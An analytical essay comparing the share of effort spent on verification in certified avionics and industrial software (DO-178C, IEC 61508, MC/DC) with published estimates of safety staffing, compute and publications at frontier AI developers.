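# Verification spending in certified software and safety spending at frontier AI developers

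## What is being compared: verification in certified software and safety work at AI developers

An aviation authority must accept written evidence that an airliner's flight-control software meets its requirements before the software goes into service. In much certified software, checking takes about half of the development effort or more. Frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, say their products could also cause catastrophic harm. The public figures for their safety work are far lower. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough count of safety staff at four such companies, which is 3.4% of their workforce according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Anthropic says safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one week of July 2026, according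 to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The verification share and the safety share measure different things. Verification means checking, by review, analysis and test, that software meets its stated requirements. The verification share is verification effort or cost divided by total development effort or cost. The safety share is the fraction of an AI developer's staff, compute or money that goes to safety work. Within one company, the fractions for staff, compute and money can differ a great deal.

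### DO-178C and IEC 61508

DO-178C is the guidance that aviation authorities accept for approving airborne software. RTCA published it in 2011 as the successor to DO-178B, which dates from 1992. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) compares DO-178C with Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. According to the paper, the maker of airborne software produces the evidence for approval, evaluators accredited by the aviation authority check it at four stages of development, and the authority oversees the evaluators. The maker therefore bears most of the cost.

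The software level determines how much evidence the maker must provide. Before applying DO-178C, engineers analyse the whole aircraft system, work out how bad the result would be if the software failed, and assign the software a level from A to E. The table is based on *DO-178C Guidance*, a page from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. An objective is one thing the maker must show.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Test coverage the maker must show |
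|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As for B, plus MC/DC and a check of the compiled program against the source code |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As for C, plus every decision reaching every outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | As for D, plus every statement running at least once, abnormal inputs, and the links between components |
| D | Minor | 26 | Every requirement |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it is more demanding than that difference suggests. People who did not write the software must do more of the checking, and the tests are harder, mainly because of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For example, code might open the spoilers, the wing panels that help a landed aircraft brake, if there is weight on the landing gear or the wheels are spinning fast. One test in which the spoilers open is enough to run every statement. Adding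 a test in which they stay shut covers both outcomes of the decision. But weight on the gear could account for both results, so the tests could pass even if the wheel-speed condition were broken. MC/DC requires tests that show each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests, one with neither condition true and one with each condition true alone. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests.

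Traceability underlies all of this. Each system requirement that software will implement must trace to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones, then to source code, and every piece of code must trace back up through the same levels. Test cases are part of the same chain. A late change to one requirement can therefore create work at every level below it.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems outside aviation. Process plants, railways and carmakers use standards derived from it. The standard applies to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 according to how reliably it must work. SIL 4 is the strictest, unlike aviation's software levels, which start with the strictest, A. For a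 function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million.

Nobody can run a test for 100 million hours, so IEC 61508 treats software much as DO-178C does, with a list of design and verification techniques that grows more demanding as the SIL rises. Ferreira and colleagues trace the habit of pairing grades with failure rates to older hardware standards, and report broad agreement that software is unlikely to reach the failure probabilities that early certification schemes aimed for. The maker of certified software spends its verification budget on evidence of careful checking against requirements, which falls some way short of a measured failure rate.

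### Verification, validation and safety assessment

Suppose the aircraft in the example lands softly on a flooded runway and its wheels skid over the water without turning. Neither condition holds, so the spoilers stay shut, even though the software has met its requirement exactly. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 after a sequence much like this one.

Verification would not have caught the problem, because the fault lay in the requirement. Validation looks for such faults by checking that the requirements are right for how people will use the system. Safety assessment is broader. Engineers list the ways the whole aircraft or plant could hurt someone, judge how severe and how likely each is, and decide what the software must guarantee. In aviation, most of this work happens outside DO-178C. A verification share usually excludes it and therefore understates an aircraft programme's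 total safety spending.

### Four kinds of safety work at an AI developer

AI developers have no common list of objectives like the one in DO-178C. Each company writes its own safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. From that comparison and what the companies publish about their own work, one can distinguish four activities that are often all called "safety".

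Safety research is the search for new methods of making AI models safe or showing that they are. Much of it concerns alignment, which in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap means ensuring that models do not cause harm on their own and behave consistently in line with the document that sets out their intended conduct. Another part is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. An ordinary avionics project includes very little research of this kind. Its engineers mostly apply methods that others developed years ago, and the project's verification share does not include the cost of developing them.

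Evaluation is testing a particular model for dangerous capabilities or unwanted behaviour. Under most of the policies, the tests check whether a model is near a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and also found commitments on when or how often to test in nine. Only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during the tests. Without that, a model may score low only because the testing was weak. Of the four activities, evaluation is the closest to verification, but the resemblance is partial. An avionics tester checks that the software does what a requirement says it should, while an evaluator is often looking for an ability that nobody specified and that the developer hopes is absent.

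Safeguards against misuse keep customers and intruders from using a model for harm. All twelve policies include them. A typical safeguard is the classifier, an automated filter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time to block things like malware development. Such a filter is part of the product rather than an inspection of it. It also uses computing power on every customer request, which a figure for research compute will not include.

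Finally, security protects the model itself, especially its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Eleven of the policies cover it. A company has strong reasons to pay for security even if it cares nothing for public safety, because the weights are among the most valuable things it owns. It is therefore debatable whether security should count as safety spending, and the choice could change an estimate considerably.

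The categories of safety work are not sharply defined, so two companies could do the same work and classify it differently. Anthropic's roadmap, for example, has headings for security, safeguards, alignment and policy work, but none for evaluation.

### What a share can hide

A share depends on what is counted as verification or safety work. In certified software, one firm may record the repair of a fault found in testing as verification, while another records it as coding. Among AI developers, the definition is sometimes missing, which is Mentat's complaint about the staff count.

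Press coverage can drop the definition behind a figure. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes Anthropic's compute figure as the share of its AI research and development compute that goes to work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Soni adds that Anthropic counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work, which lowers the share. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same measurement for Bloomberg as the part of the company's "computing resources" that went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is a much narrower activity, and "computing resources", read literally, would include everything Anthropic uses to serve its customers.

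The denominator can distort the comparison just as much. If a developer hires a thousand salespeople, its safety share of staff falls even if it keeps every safety researcher. Serving customers takes a lot of computing power, so the same safety work is a larger share of R&D compute than of all compute. In certified software, if tools make code cheaper to write, the verification share rises even if the amount of testing stays the same.

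The choice of unit also affects the comparison. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model, so a company could put a tenth of its researchers on safety and still use a much smaller share of its compute for it. The verification share mostly measures labour, so the share of staff working on safety is a closer match, though better staff counts are needed. A high share in any unit doesn't prove that a product is safe, because a firm that tests slowly by hand will have a higher verification share than one that gets the same evidence from automated tools.

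### A simple model of the developer's choice

Why would one kind of firm spend so much more of its effort on checking than another? It helps to write down what a firm gains and loses. Suppose a developer chooses its safety spending, s, so as to make the following total as small as possible:

s + D(s) + q · p(s) · min(L, A)

For a maker of certified software, s is mainly spending on verification. For an AI developer, it covers the four activities above. D(s) is the cost of delay, meaning the sales a firm loses and the ground it loses to competitors before its product is released. D normally rises with s because tests and reviews take time, although finding a fault early can save time later.

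The last term is the amount the firm expects to pay for a serious failure. The chance of such a failure is p(s), which falls as spending rises, provided the spending works. L is the harm the failure would do to everyone, in money, and A is the assets the firm can lose. The firm counts only the smaller of the two, min(L, A), because nobody can collect more from a company than it has. Finally, q is the chance that the firm is made to pay after a failure. It can be less than 1 because victims may be unable to trace the harm to the product, or the law may give them no claim.

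The firm keeps adding to s until one more dollar of safety, together with the delay it brings, costs as much as it takes off the expected bill:

1 + D′(s) = −q · p′(s) · min(L, A)

The prime marks the change for each extra dollar. Someone who cared about all the harm would replace min(L, A) with the full L and set q to one. They would also leave out part of D, because a sale lost to a rival hurts the firm but hardly hurts the public. For each of these reasons, the firm's own best choice of s tends to be too low. D also depends on what rivals do, which may be why Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that its numbers would probably shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress. The post's introduction does not give the direction of that shift.

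Approval before sale adds the condition that a firm may sell only if e(s) ≥ E, where e(s) is the evidence of safety that spending s produces and E is the threshold that an authority has set. If the firm's own preferred spending already yields enough evidence, its spending doesn't change. Any other firm must spend up to the threshold or give up the product, and then q, L and A hardly affect the amount, because the firm is paying for permission to sell. The software levels of DO-178C are in effect a schedule of values for E.

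Evidence and safety are separate quantities in the model because one can rise without the other. Ferreira and colleagues cite one expert who calls the belief that standards like DO-178C work "superstition". If that critic is right, makers of certified software spend heavily to raise e but barely change p. The threshold can also be less strict than it appears. Under Common Criteria, the vendor picks the testing laboratory, and critics say vendors may pick lenient ones.

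A low safety share s can thus have very different causes, and the share alone does not show which one applies. The firm may expect never to pay (a small q), may have too little to lose (a small A), may face a steep cost of delay, or may have no threshold to meet. Spending may also not yet have much effect. If p hardly falls and e hardly rises however much a developer spends, then even a firm that expected to pay for every dollar of harm would spend little.

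The model is crude. It leaves out the consciences of founders and staff, and it covers lost reputation only if one extends A to include future sales. It also treats s as a single sum, although the four activities affect different terms. Safeguards lower p for a product already on sale, evaluation mostly adds to e, and research may change what later spending achieves, for competitors as well as for the firm that paid for it. Finally, s is an amount of money, while the public figures are shares, so a developer with an enormous training budget could spend more on safety than any avionics firm spends on verification and still report a safety share of a few percent.

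## How much certified software effort goes to verification, and why

Most of an avionics firm's verification spending pays engineers to read requirements, designs and code, write tests, work out why a test failed or missed a line of code, and keep records that let an outsider follow their work. DO-178C describes these tasks in detail. Good figures for the hours they take are harder to find, and several of the percentages that people cite come from rules of thumb or from firms that sell tools and advice.

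### The checks in order

*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes the four processes that make up development under DO-178. Engineers write high-level requirements from what the aircraft system needs, turn those into a design with low-level requirements, write the source code, and load the compiled program onto the target computer. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it without further information. Someone then has to check the output of every process, both on its own and against the input it came from.

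*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for high-level requirements. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, conform to the project's standards, trace to system requirements, and use accurate algorithms. A requirement that the software open the spoilers "promptly" after landing isn't verifiable, because nobody can write a test for "promptly". Changing it to "within 0.2 seconds" makes it testable, but a reviewer must then check whether the target computer can respond that quickly. A large project can have thousands of requirements. For every thousand, reviewers may have to make up to 7,000 judgements before design begins.

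Reviewers ask similar questions about the design and the code. They check whether each low-level requirement complies with the high-level one above it, and whether the code does what the low-level requirement specifies and nothing more. They do this mostly by reading.

The next step is testing, where testers must derive their tests from the requirements and may not use the code's internal structure, as Sun, Brain and colleagues (2017) explain in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*. The group, from Oxford University, Rolls-Royce, the engineering firm Altran and Rapita Systems, gives an example of how quickly the number of tests grows. Suppose a requirement applies when M is at least 0 and N is at most 1,000. Three tests satisfy MC/DC: one with both conditions true, and two with only one condition false, a different one each time. But errors tend to occur at the edges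 of a range, where a programmer may have written "greater than" instead of "at least". Testing M = 0 separately from M > 0, and N = 1,000 separately from N < 1,000, raises the number of tests from three to eight. Testers also need robustness tests, which check how the program handles abnormal inputs.

Engineers measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran, only after these tests exist. A tool measures the coverage, but an engineer has to work out why some code didn't run. The testers may have missed a case, or the requirements may have left something out. The code may also be dead code, which serves no requirement and must be removed. Or it may be meant for mechanics to use on the ground, in which case the maker must show that it can't run by accident in flight. By the usual milestones, development is complete when verification is only about half done, so much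 of this work happens when changes are most expensive.

Traceability links the steps and exposes further mistakes. If a low-level requirement has no parent, someone may have added a function that nobody asked for, and the project has to assess whether it is safe. Firms may keep these links by hand, but virtually every project uses a commercial tool, according to Hilderman in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, a white paper from the consultancy AFuzion.

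At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do much of the checking, so a second engineer has to learn enough about the item to judge it. An approved tool can sometimes replace that engineer, but approval also costs money. A tool that only does checks needs its own requirements and tests. If a firm wants to use generated flight code without checking it, the tool that generates the code needs about the same evidence as the flight software itself.

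DO-178C specifies its checks more clearly than it explains why they should make software safe. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. It observes that the reasoning from evidence to conclusion is difficult to discern, and that the whole argument depends on system requirements and a safety process outside DO-178C. This affects cost, because if nobody can say exactly how much an objective contributes to safety, a firm has no good basis for proposing to do less work on it.

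### Counting objectives

DO-178C lists its objectives in ten tables in an annex. Five of them, A-3 to A-7, cover verification of the requirements, the design, the code and its integration, the compiled program (by testing), and the verification itself. *Beyond Tradition* (2023), a study of agile methods under DO-178C, gives the title of A-7 as "Verification of Verification Process Results". That table includes structural coverage. The five tables contain 7, 13, 9, 5 and 9 objectives, a total of 43 of the 71 at level A, which confirms the usually quoted figure.

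| Software level | All objectives | Verification objectives | Verification as part of all objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 43 | 61% | 33 |
| B | 69 | 41 | 59% | 21 |
| C | 62 | 34 | 55% | 8 |
| D | 26 | 9 | 35% | 5 |

The last column is from Rapita Systems. Other published counts are 30, 18, 5 and 2. The two lists differ by three at every level, possibly because only one includes the three objectives on liaison with the certification authority. Either way, 25 more objectives need independence at level A than at level C, although level A has only nine more objectives in total.

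The 61% is a share of objectives, so it doesn't measure the share of hours spent on verification. "Algorithms are accurate" is one objective whether the software contains one simple formula or a navigation system. MC/DC is also one objective, and so is the requirement that the developer's plans cover the right activities. Hilderman estimates that moving from level D to level C raises the effort by 35%, even though the number of objectives more than doubles, from 26 to 62.

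### An MC/DC example

Suppose a program must act when "(A and B) or C" is true. Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, in the order A, B, C, these four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Result of the decision |
|---|---|
| 110 | True |
| 010 | False |
| 100 | False |
| 011 | True |

These pairs isolate each condition:

- A: 110 and 010. B is true and C is false in both, so only A can explain the change.
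- B: 110 and 100. Here A stays true and C stays false.
- C: 010 and 011. A is false in both, so "A and B" is false whatever happens, and C alone decides.

Tests 110 and 010 alone produce both outcomes, which is all that level B requires of this decision. But both tests would still pass if the programmer had made the serious mistake of misplacing the brackets and writing "A and (B or C)". The fourth test, 011, would fail, because the faulty program gives false where the required result is true.

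MC/DC can also miss errors. If the programmer mistakenly wrote "either (A and B) or C, but not both", all four tests would still pass, because the fault appears only with 111, which isn't among them. A tester would have to run all eight combinations to be certain of catching every such error. For a decision with ten conditions, that means 1,024 tests, against a minimum of eleven for MC/DC. NASA's *SWE-219*, a page of its software engineering handbook, describes MC/DC as a compromise between rigour and effort. The page also mistakenly lists MC/DC under level B of DO-178B, but DO-178B and its successor require it only at level A. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for all safety-critical software in its own projects, and any shortfall needs a waiver. For bought-in operating systems such as VxWorks, its guidance accepts that a project may be unable to reach 100% and may have to rely on the vendor's certification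 and past testing.

The best-known measurement of the effort MC/DC requires comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (2000), by Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson. They ran functional tests on the attitude-control software of a small scientific spacecraft, then added tests until they reached MC/DC. The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. It also found important errors that the functional tests could not have detected, contrary to a common industry complaint that MC/DC was expensive and found nothing new.

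The 40% figure comes from one program and is a share of testing time, so the share of total development is smaller. If testing took half of a project, MC/DC would take a fifth of it. The figure also doesn't show that level A costs far more than level B, because Dupuy and Leveson compared MC/DC with functional testing alone, and level B software already needs decision coverage. They found MC/DC not much harder to reach than condition/decision coverage, a weaker criterion in which every condition and every decision takes both values but no condition has to change the result by itself. That fits Hilderman's view that the difference in software cost between levels A and B is minor. He thinks the large step comes at level C, where testers must cover low-level requirements and run every statement, because those tests usually exercise 80 to 90% of the branches already.

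### How IEC 61508 raises the demands

For each SIL, the list of techniques in IEC 61508 marks a technique as recommended, highly recommended, or neither. A maker who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and agree it with the assessor. The entries for structural coverage in the 2010 edition show how the demands increase:

| 100% coverage of | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
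|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points (every routine called) | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Statements | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Branches | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Conditions (MC/DC) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

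The steps resemble those between software levels D and A. Independence also increases, but here the requirement applies to the assessor who judges whether the system has achieved functional safety. Under IEC 61508, the assessor can be an independent person at SIL 1 but must come from an independent organisation at SIL 4.

Two SIL 3 projects may do rather different amounts of verification because a maker can argue for alternatives, so a standard percentage for each SIL is less meaningful than it would be for a software level. Escribano-Barreno and García-Valls (2015) write in *Supporting the monitoring of the verification process of critical systems'software* that development cost is directly related to the required safety level, and that it can double if a project doesn't consider safety requirements from the beginning. One of them worked at Indra, a Spanish company that builds such systems,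 so these judgements draw on industrial experience. They cover whole projects and don't give a separate amount for verification.

Escribano-Barreno and García-Valls also cite an analysis in which wrong specifications caused around 44% of system failures, and design and development about 15%. The numbers match those in *Out of Control*, a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive of 34 control-system incidents, which are too few to support a precise percentage. But if the true share is anywhere near 44%, much verification effort goes into checking software against requirements that are the most common cause of failure.

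### Days per procedure and the cost of certification

Sun and colleagues give one of the few figures for a specific task. In their experience, developing the tests for one procedure's low-level requirements takes two days on average, including debugging and review. They then estimate 50 person-years for a program of 250,000 lines, with 25 lines in the average procedure. But those inputs give 10,000 procedures and 20,000 days of work, which is 80 to 91 person-years at 220 to 250 working days a year. The two-day figure is therefore a better basis for estimates than the total, though it is a recollection by experienced people, some of whose employers had a product to sell for this task.

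At two days per 25 lines, an engineer completes this one kind of test for 12.5 lines a day. Reviews, high-level tests and coverage analysis take additional time.

Much of this work remains manual partly because human judgement finds many of the faults. *Reverse Engineering Software and Digital Systems*, a study the FAA commissioned from George Romanski and Mike DeWalt, looked at projects that reconstruct requirements from existing code. It used records from 13 projects with 250,000 lines in total. Engineers found 77% of the problems by judgement: 54% through analysis, 15% in reviews, and 8% by chance while working on something else. Tests and coverage measurement found the rest. The records came from Verocel, a verification company where Romanski worked, and people on this kind of project spend unusually long reading old code. The percentages also count problems rather than hours, and a firm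 may spend many hours on tests that find few problems. Even so, they give a reason to doubt that faster test tools alone would remove most of the cost.

Sun and colleagues tried to automate the low-level tests. They wrote the requirements in a formal notation and used a model checker, a program that searches through a system's possible states, to generate test inputs from them. On two Rolls-Royce components, a health monitor and a temperature sensor, the generated tests ran every statement in ten of eleven subprograms and 69% of the statements in the other. This is good statement coverage, though level A also requires MC/DC. We can't tell from these results how many hours the method saves, because somebody has to write the formal requirements first.

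DO-178C also allows firms to replace certain tests with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013), written partly by people from Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, describes successful use at both companies. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2017 that few businesses were considering proof because of its perceived cost. These accounts could both be true if proof is worth the cost mainly for large aircraft makers that can spread the cost of expertise over many programmes. Aircraft makers might also value proof more for other benefits than for the tests it replaces. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

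Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, compared two level A projects at one company. One used the traditional waterfall sequence, in which each stage finishes before the next begins, and the other used Scrum, which works in short cycles. Total effort per requirement was 76% lower with Scrum, and defect density was less than half as high. Umer lists increased verification and validation effort as a drawback of Scrum, because the team had to repeat checks in every cycle. This probably means that verification and validation took a larger share of a much smaller total, not more hours per requirement. The whole Scrum project used only 24% as much effort per requirement as the waterfall project, so if verification and validation hours had risen, they could have made up at most 24% of the waterfall effort, which would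 be very low for level A. With only two projects and two teams, it's also hard to know how much of the saving came from Scrum.

Hilderman estimates that DO-178C adds 25 to 40% to initial software engineering costs, based on AFuzion's consulting work on more than 250 projects. AFuzion sells training and advice on reducing these costs, so it has reasons to tell customers both that the cost is real and that it is manageable. His more detailed estimates are hard to reconcile with this range. He puts level D 15% above ordinary software of medium quality and level C 35% above level D, which makes level C about 55% more expensive than ordinary software (1.15 × 1.35 ≈ 1.55). Levels B and A cost more still. Perhaps the 25 to 40% assumes a developer that already had good processes, but since this is unknown, it is safer to treat 25% as a low estimate and 55% as a plausible higher one.

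### What ordinary software spends

Every software firm tests, so the comparison needs a baseline. Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) gives the most famous one. Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, allotted a third of a schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and a quarter to testing the whole system. He noted that few projects planned to spend half their time on testing, but most ended up doing so. Glenford Myers's *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) gave a similar rule of thumb, that testing takes about 50% of elapsed time and over 50% of cost.

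Many later statements that "testing takes half" go back to these two books. Both report experience from the 1960s and 1970s, when a programmer might wait hours for the computer to run a program once. Brooks also measured calendar time rather than labour. A project with six programmers for the first half of its schedule and three testers for the second spends half its time but only a third of its labour on testing. His "testing" also includes finding and repairing faults, which an avionics firm may record as development.

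Newer surveys give lower numbers. The *World Quality Report*, an annual survey by the consultancy Capgemini and partners, put quality assurance and testing at 35% of companies' IT budgets in 2015 and 26% in 2017. Capgemini and its partners sell testing services, and the survey relies on what managers say they spend. IT budgets also cover things like laptops and data centres, so testing would be a larger share of spending on software development alone.

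In his 2020 work on the cost of poor software quality, which Bernardi and colleagues cite, Herb Krasner estimated that almost half of the money spent on a large system over 25 years goes to finding and fixing bugs. Because this figure includes fixing bugs and covers decades of maintenance after release, it can't serve as a baseline for the verification share of a new product, though the two numbers are similar and easy to confuse.

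A reasonable range for verification in ordinary software is roughly 25 to 50% of development effort. The 50% figure is old and the 25% figure is a share of a broader budget, so neither is a reliable measure of how much checking a modern software team does.

### How much of the share certification explains

Suppose an ordinary project spends 40% of its effort on verification, and certification adds 30% to the total effort, all of it for verification. For every 100 units of original effort, the certified project spends 70 of its 130 units on verification, or 54%.

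A project can report that more than half of its effort goes to verification even though certification raised that share by only 14 percentage points. For example, if a project takes 130 units of effort, 40 might be checks the firm would have done anyway, 30 verification added for certification, and 60 everything else. Verification's share is then 70/130, or 54%, compared with 40% without certification. Certification accounts for 30/130, or 23%, of the total effort. More generally, if v is the ordinary verification share, x the added effort as a fraction of the original total, and f the fraction of the added effort that goes to verification, the new share is (v + f·x)/(1 + x).

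| Ordinary verification share | Cost that certification adds | Part of the added cost that is verification | Verification share after certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | All | 52% |
| 40% | 30% | All | 54% |
| 40% | 40% | All | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | All | 61% |
| 40% | 30% | Half | 42% |
| 25% | 30% | All | 42% |
| 50% | 30% | All | 62% |

The fifth row matters because assuming that all the extra cost goes to verification overstates verification's share. DO-178C also requires plans, more detailed requirements, version control for every document, and quality assurance, none of which is verification as the five tables define it. If only half of the surcharge pays for verification, certification barely changes the share, even though it makes the project a good deal more expensive. The result is also quite sensitive to the baseline, for which the evidence is weakest.

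The formula is also useful for judging higher claims. For verification to reach 75% of effort from a baseline of 40%, certification would have to add 140% to the cost of the project, even if every extra hour went to verification. An inexperienced team's first project at level A might see such an increase, especially if the team discovers late that its requirements are untestable. But a typical increase of 140% would contradict the surcharges Hilderman reports from practice.

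For typical certified projects, these assumptions give a verification share of about 40 to 60%. "About half" is a fair summary, but it comes from combining rough estimates, not from averaging a large sample of measured projects. Firms accept the expense because they can't sell the product without the evidence, but they would budget for much of the checking even if no authority required it.

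## How many people work on safety at frontier AI developers

As of March 2026, none of the leading AI developers had published a count of its safety staff. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for figures, and they declined. She then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate the number from public sources. Her column reported an estimate of 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of an estimated combined workforce of more than 11,000.

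### What Glass.ai counted

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Its broad definition included people who align models with human values, people who keep the systems secure, and people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis.

Job titles are a poor guide to who works on safety at these companies, because almost any researcher or engineer could be a "member of technical staff". Glass.ai tried to include people with such titles who might work on safety. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Bounty participants are usually outsiders, so the 373 could include people who are not among the 11,000 employees.

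The only company figure in the column is 119 for Anthropic, which leaves 254 for the other three together.

Olson accepts that the search probably missed people, because someone whose LinkedIn profile shows only a generic title and an employer would be hard to identify. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an "extensive team" across the company. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply.

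The companies know their own staff far better than Glass.ai does, so their objection deserves some weight. But they could easily have settled the matter by publishing their own figures, and a company whose true share was, say, 30% would have had good reason to do so. They may have kept quiet because rivals recruit from the same small group of people, though a rounded percentage would reveal very little.

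### How far off the count could be

If Glass.ai missed some fraction of the safety staff, the safety share of staff rises as follows:

| Part of the safety staff that Glass.ai missed | Actual safety staff | Safety share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 373 | 3.4% |
| Half | 746 | 6.8% |
| Two thirds | 1,119 | 10.2% |
| Nine tenths | 3,730 | 33.9% |

These percentages are slightly too high, because they are based on 11,000 employees and the estimate was "more than 11,000". With 12,000 employees, the percentage in the first row would be 3.1%.

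Even if Glass.ai missed two thirds of the safety workers, their true share would be only about a tenth. For the share to be 40%, the low end of the range for verification in certified projects, Glass.ai would have to have found only about one in twelve of them.

The average also hides differences between the companies. DeepMind has about 4,000 staff, and those who work on scientific problems such as protein folding lower the combined share even though their work has little to do with the chatbots that worry most people. According to Olson, a core team of roughly a dozen did most of the protein-folding research that won DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize in 2024. She cites it as a small project that attracted a lot of attention, but it is also a reason not to judge a research team by its size. Headcount is a better measure for reviewing and testing, where the amount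 of work depends more directly on how much there is to check.

### Safety work spread across teams

Anthropic also told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". This differs from the claim about day jobs. If Glass.ai missed people who work on safety full time, Anthropic could correct the figure by counting them. But if many engineers spend a small part of each week on safety, a headcount of specialists will always omit that work. Full-time equivalents, in which two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one, would be a better measure.

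Counting employees who spend part of their time on safety could raise the share substantially. If the other 10,627 employees at the four companies each spent 5% of their time on safety, or two hours in a 40-hour week, they would add 531 full-time equivalents and bring the share to 8.2%. At 10% of their time, the share would be 13.1%. Both assumptions are generous, since the 10,627 include people in sales, finance and law.

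Organising the work this way makes sense because an engineer who understands a training run may notice a problem long before a separate safety team hears about it, when it is easier to fix. Lindsay's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* describes one example, Anthropic's Safeguards team, whose engineers build safety into the company's products. But Safeguards is a named team with its own job advertisements, so outsiders can find at least some of its members, whereas the claim that safety is everywhere depends on work they can't see.

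Anthropic could measure the safety work that staff do alongside other duties. It later calculated the share of its research compute that went to safety, and it could ask staff to divide their working hours in the same way. Avionics engineers also do a lot of verification alongside other duties, and a firm that records hours by task can still total the time spent on it.

Spreading the work also makes independence harder to establish. An engineer who assesses the safety of her own training run wouldn't meet DO-178C's requirement for independent checking.

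Anthropic's claim is plausible, so the true share is probably higher than 3.4%. But without a figure from the company, outsiders can't tell whether the part-time work adds one percentage point or ten.

### A narrower count of safety researchers

A list of AI safety organisations from September 2025 gives much smaller numbers. Its compiler used websites and research agendas to estimate how many full-time equivalents each organisation had in technical safety research. The estimates were 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, a total of 85. A companion list of people in policy, governance and advocacy added ten each for OpenAI and DeepMind. The total for the whole field was about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work.

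The count of 40 for Anthropic is about a third of the 119 people Glass.ai found there six months later. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from different definitions. The compiler tried to include only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, while Glass.ai also included security staff and temporary fellows. The choice of definition may therefore affect the count about as much as Glass.ai missing two thirds of the people would.

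The list is too rough to calculate a safety share from. One reader was surprised by how low the company numbers were, and the compiler agreed that they might be underestimates. The list also mistakenly includes one research organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, about six in seven technical safety researchers worked outside these three companies, at places like universities, non-profits and government institutes. AI developers can use much of what those researchers publish without employing them.

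### Safety's share of published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead of people. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share changed over time.

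The results are trends, not a single percentage for each company. Safety's share of publications fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The author concluded that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally, despite Anthropic's reputation as the safety company.

That conclusion rests on very few publications. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change an average year's share by about 17 percentage points. Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate site, which the study seems to have missed, and this could explain some of the fall. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its share. The author acknowledges that a blog post and a paper are not equivalent, and suspects that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more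 vocal.

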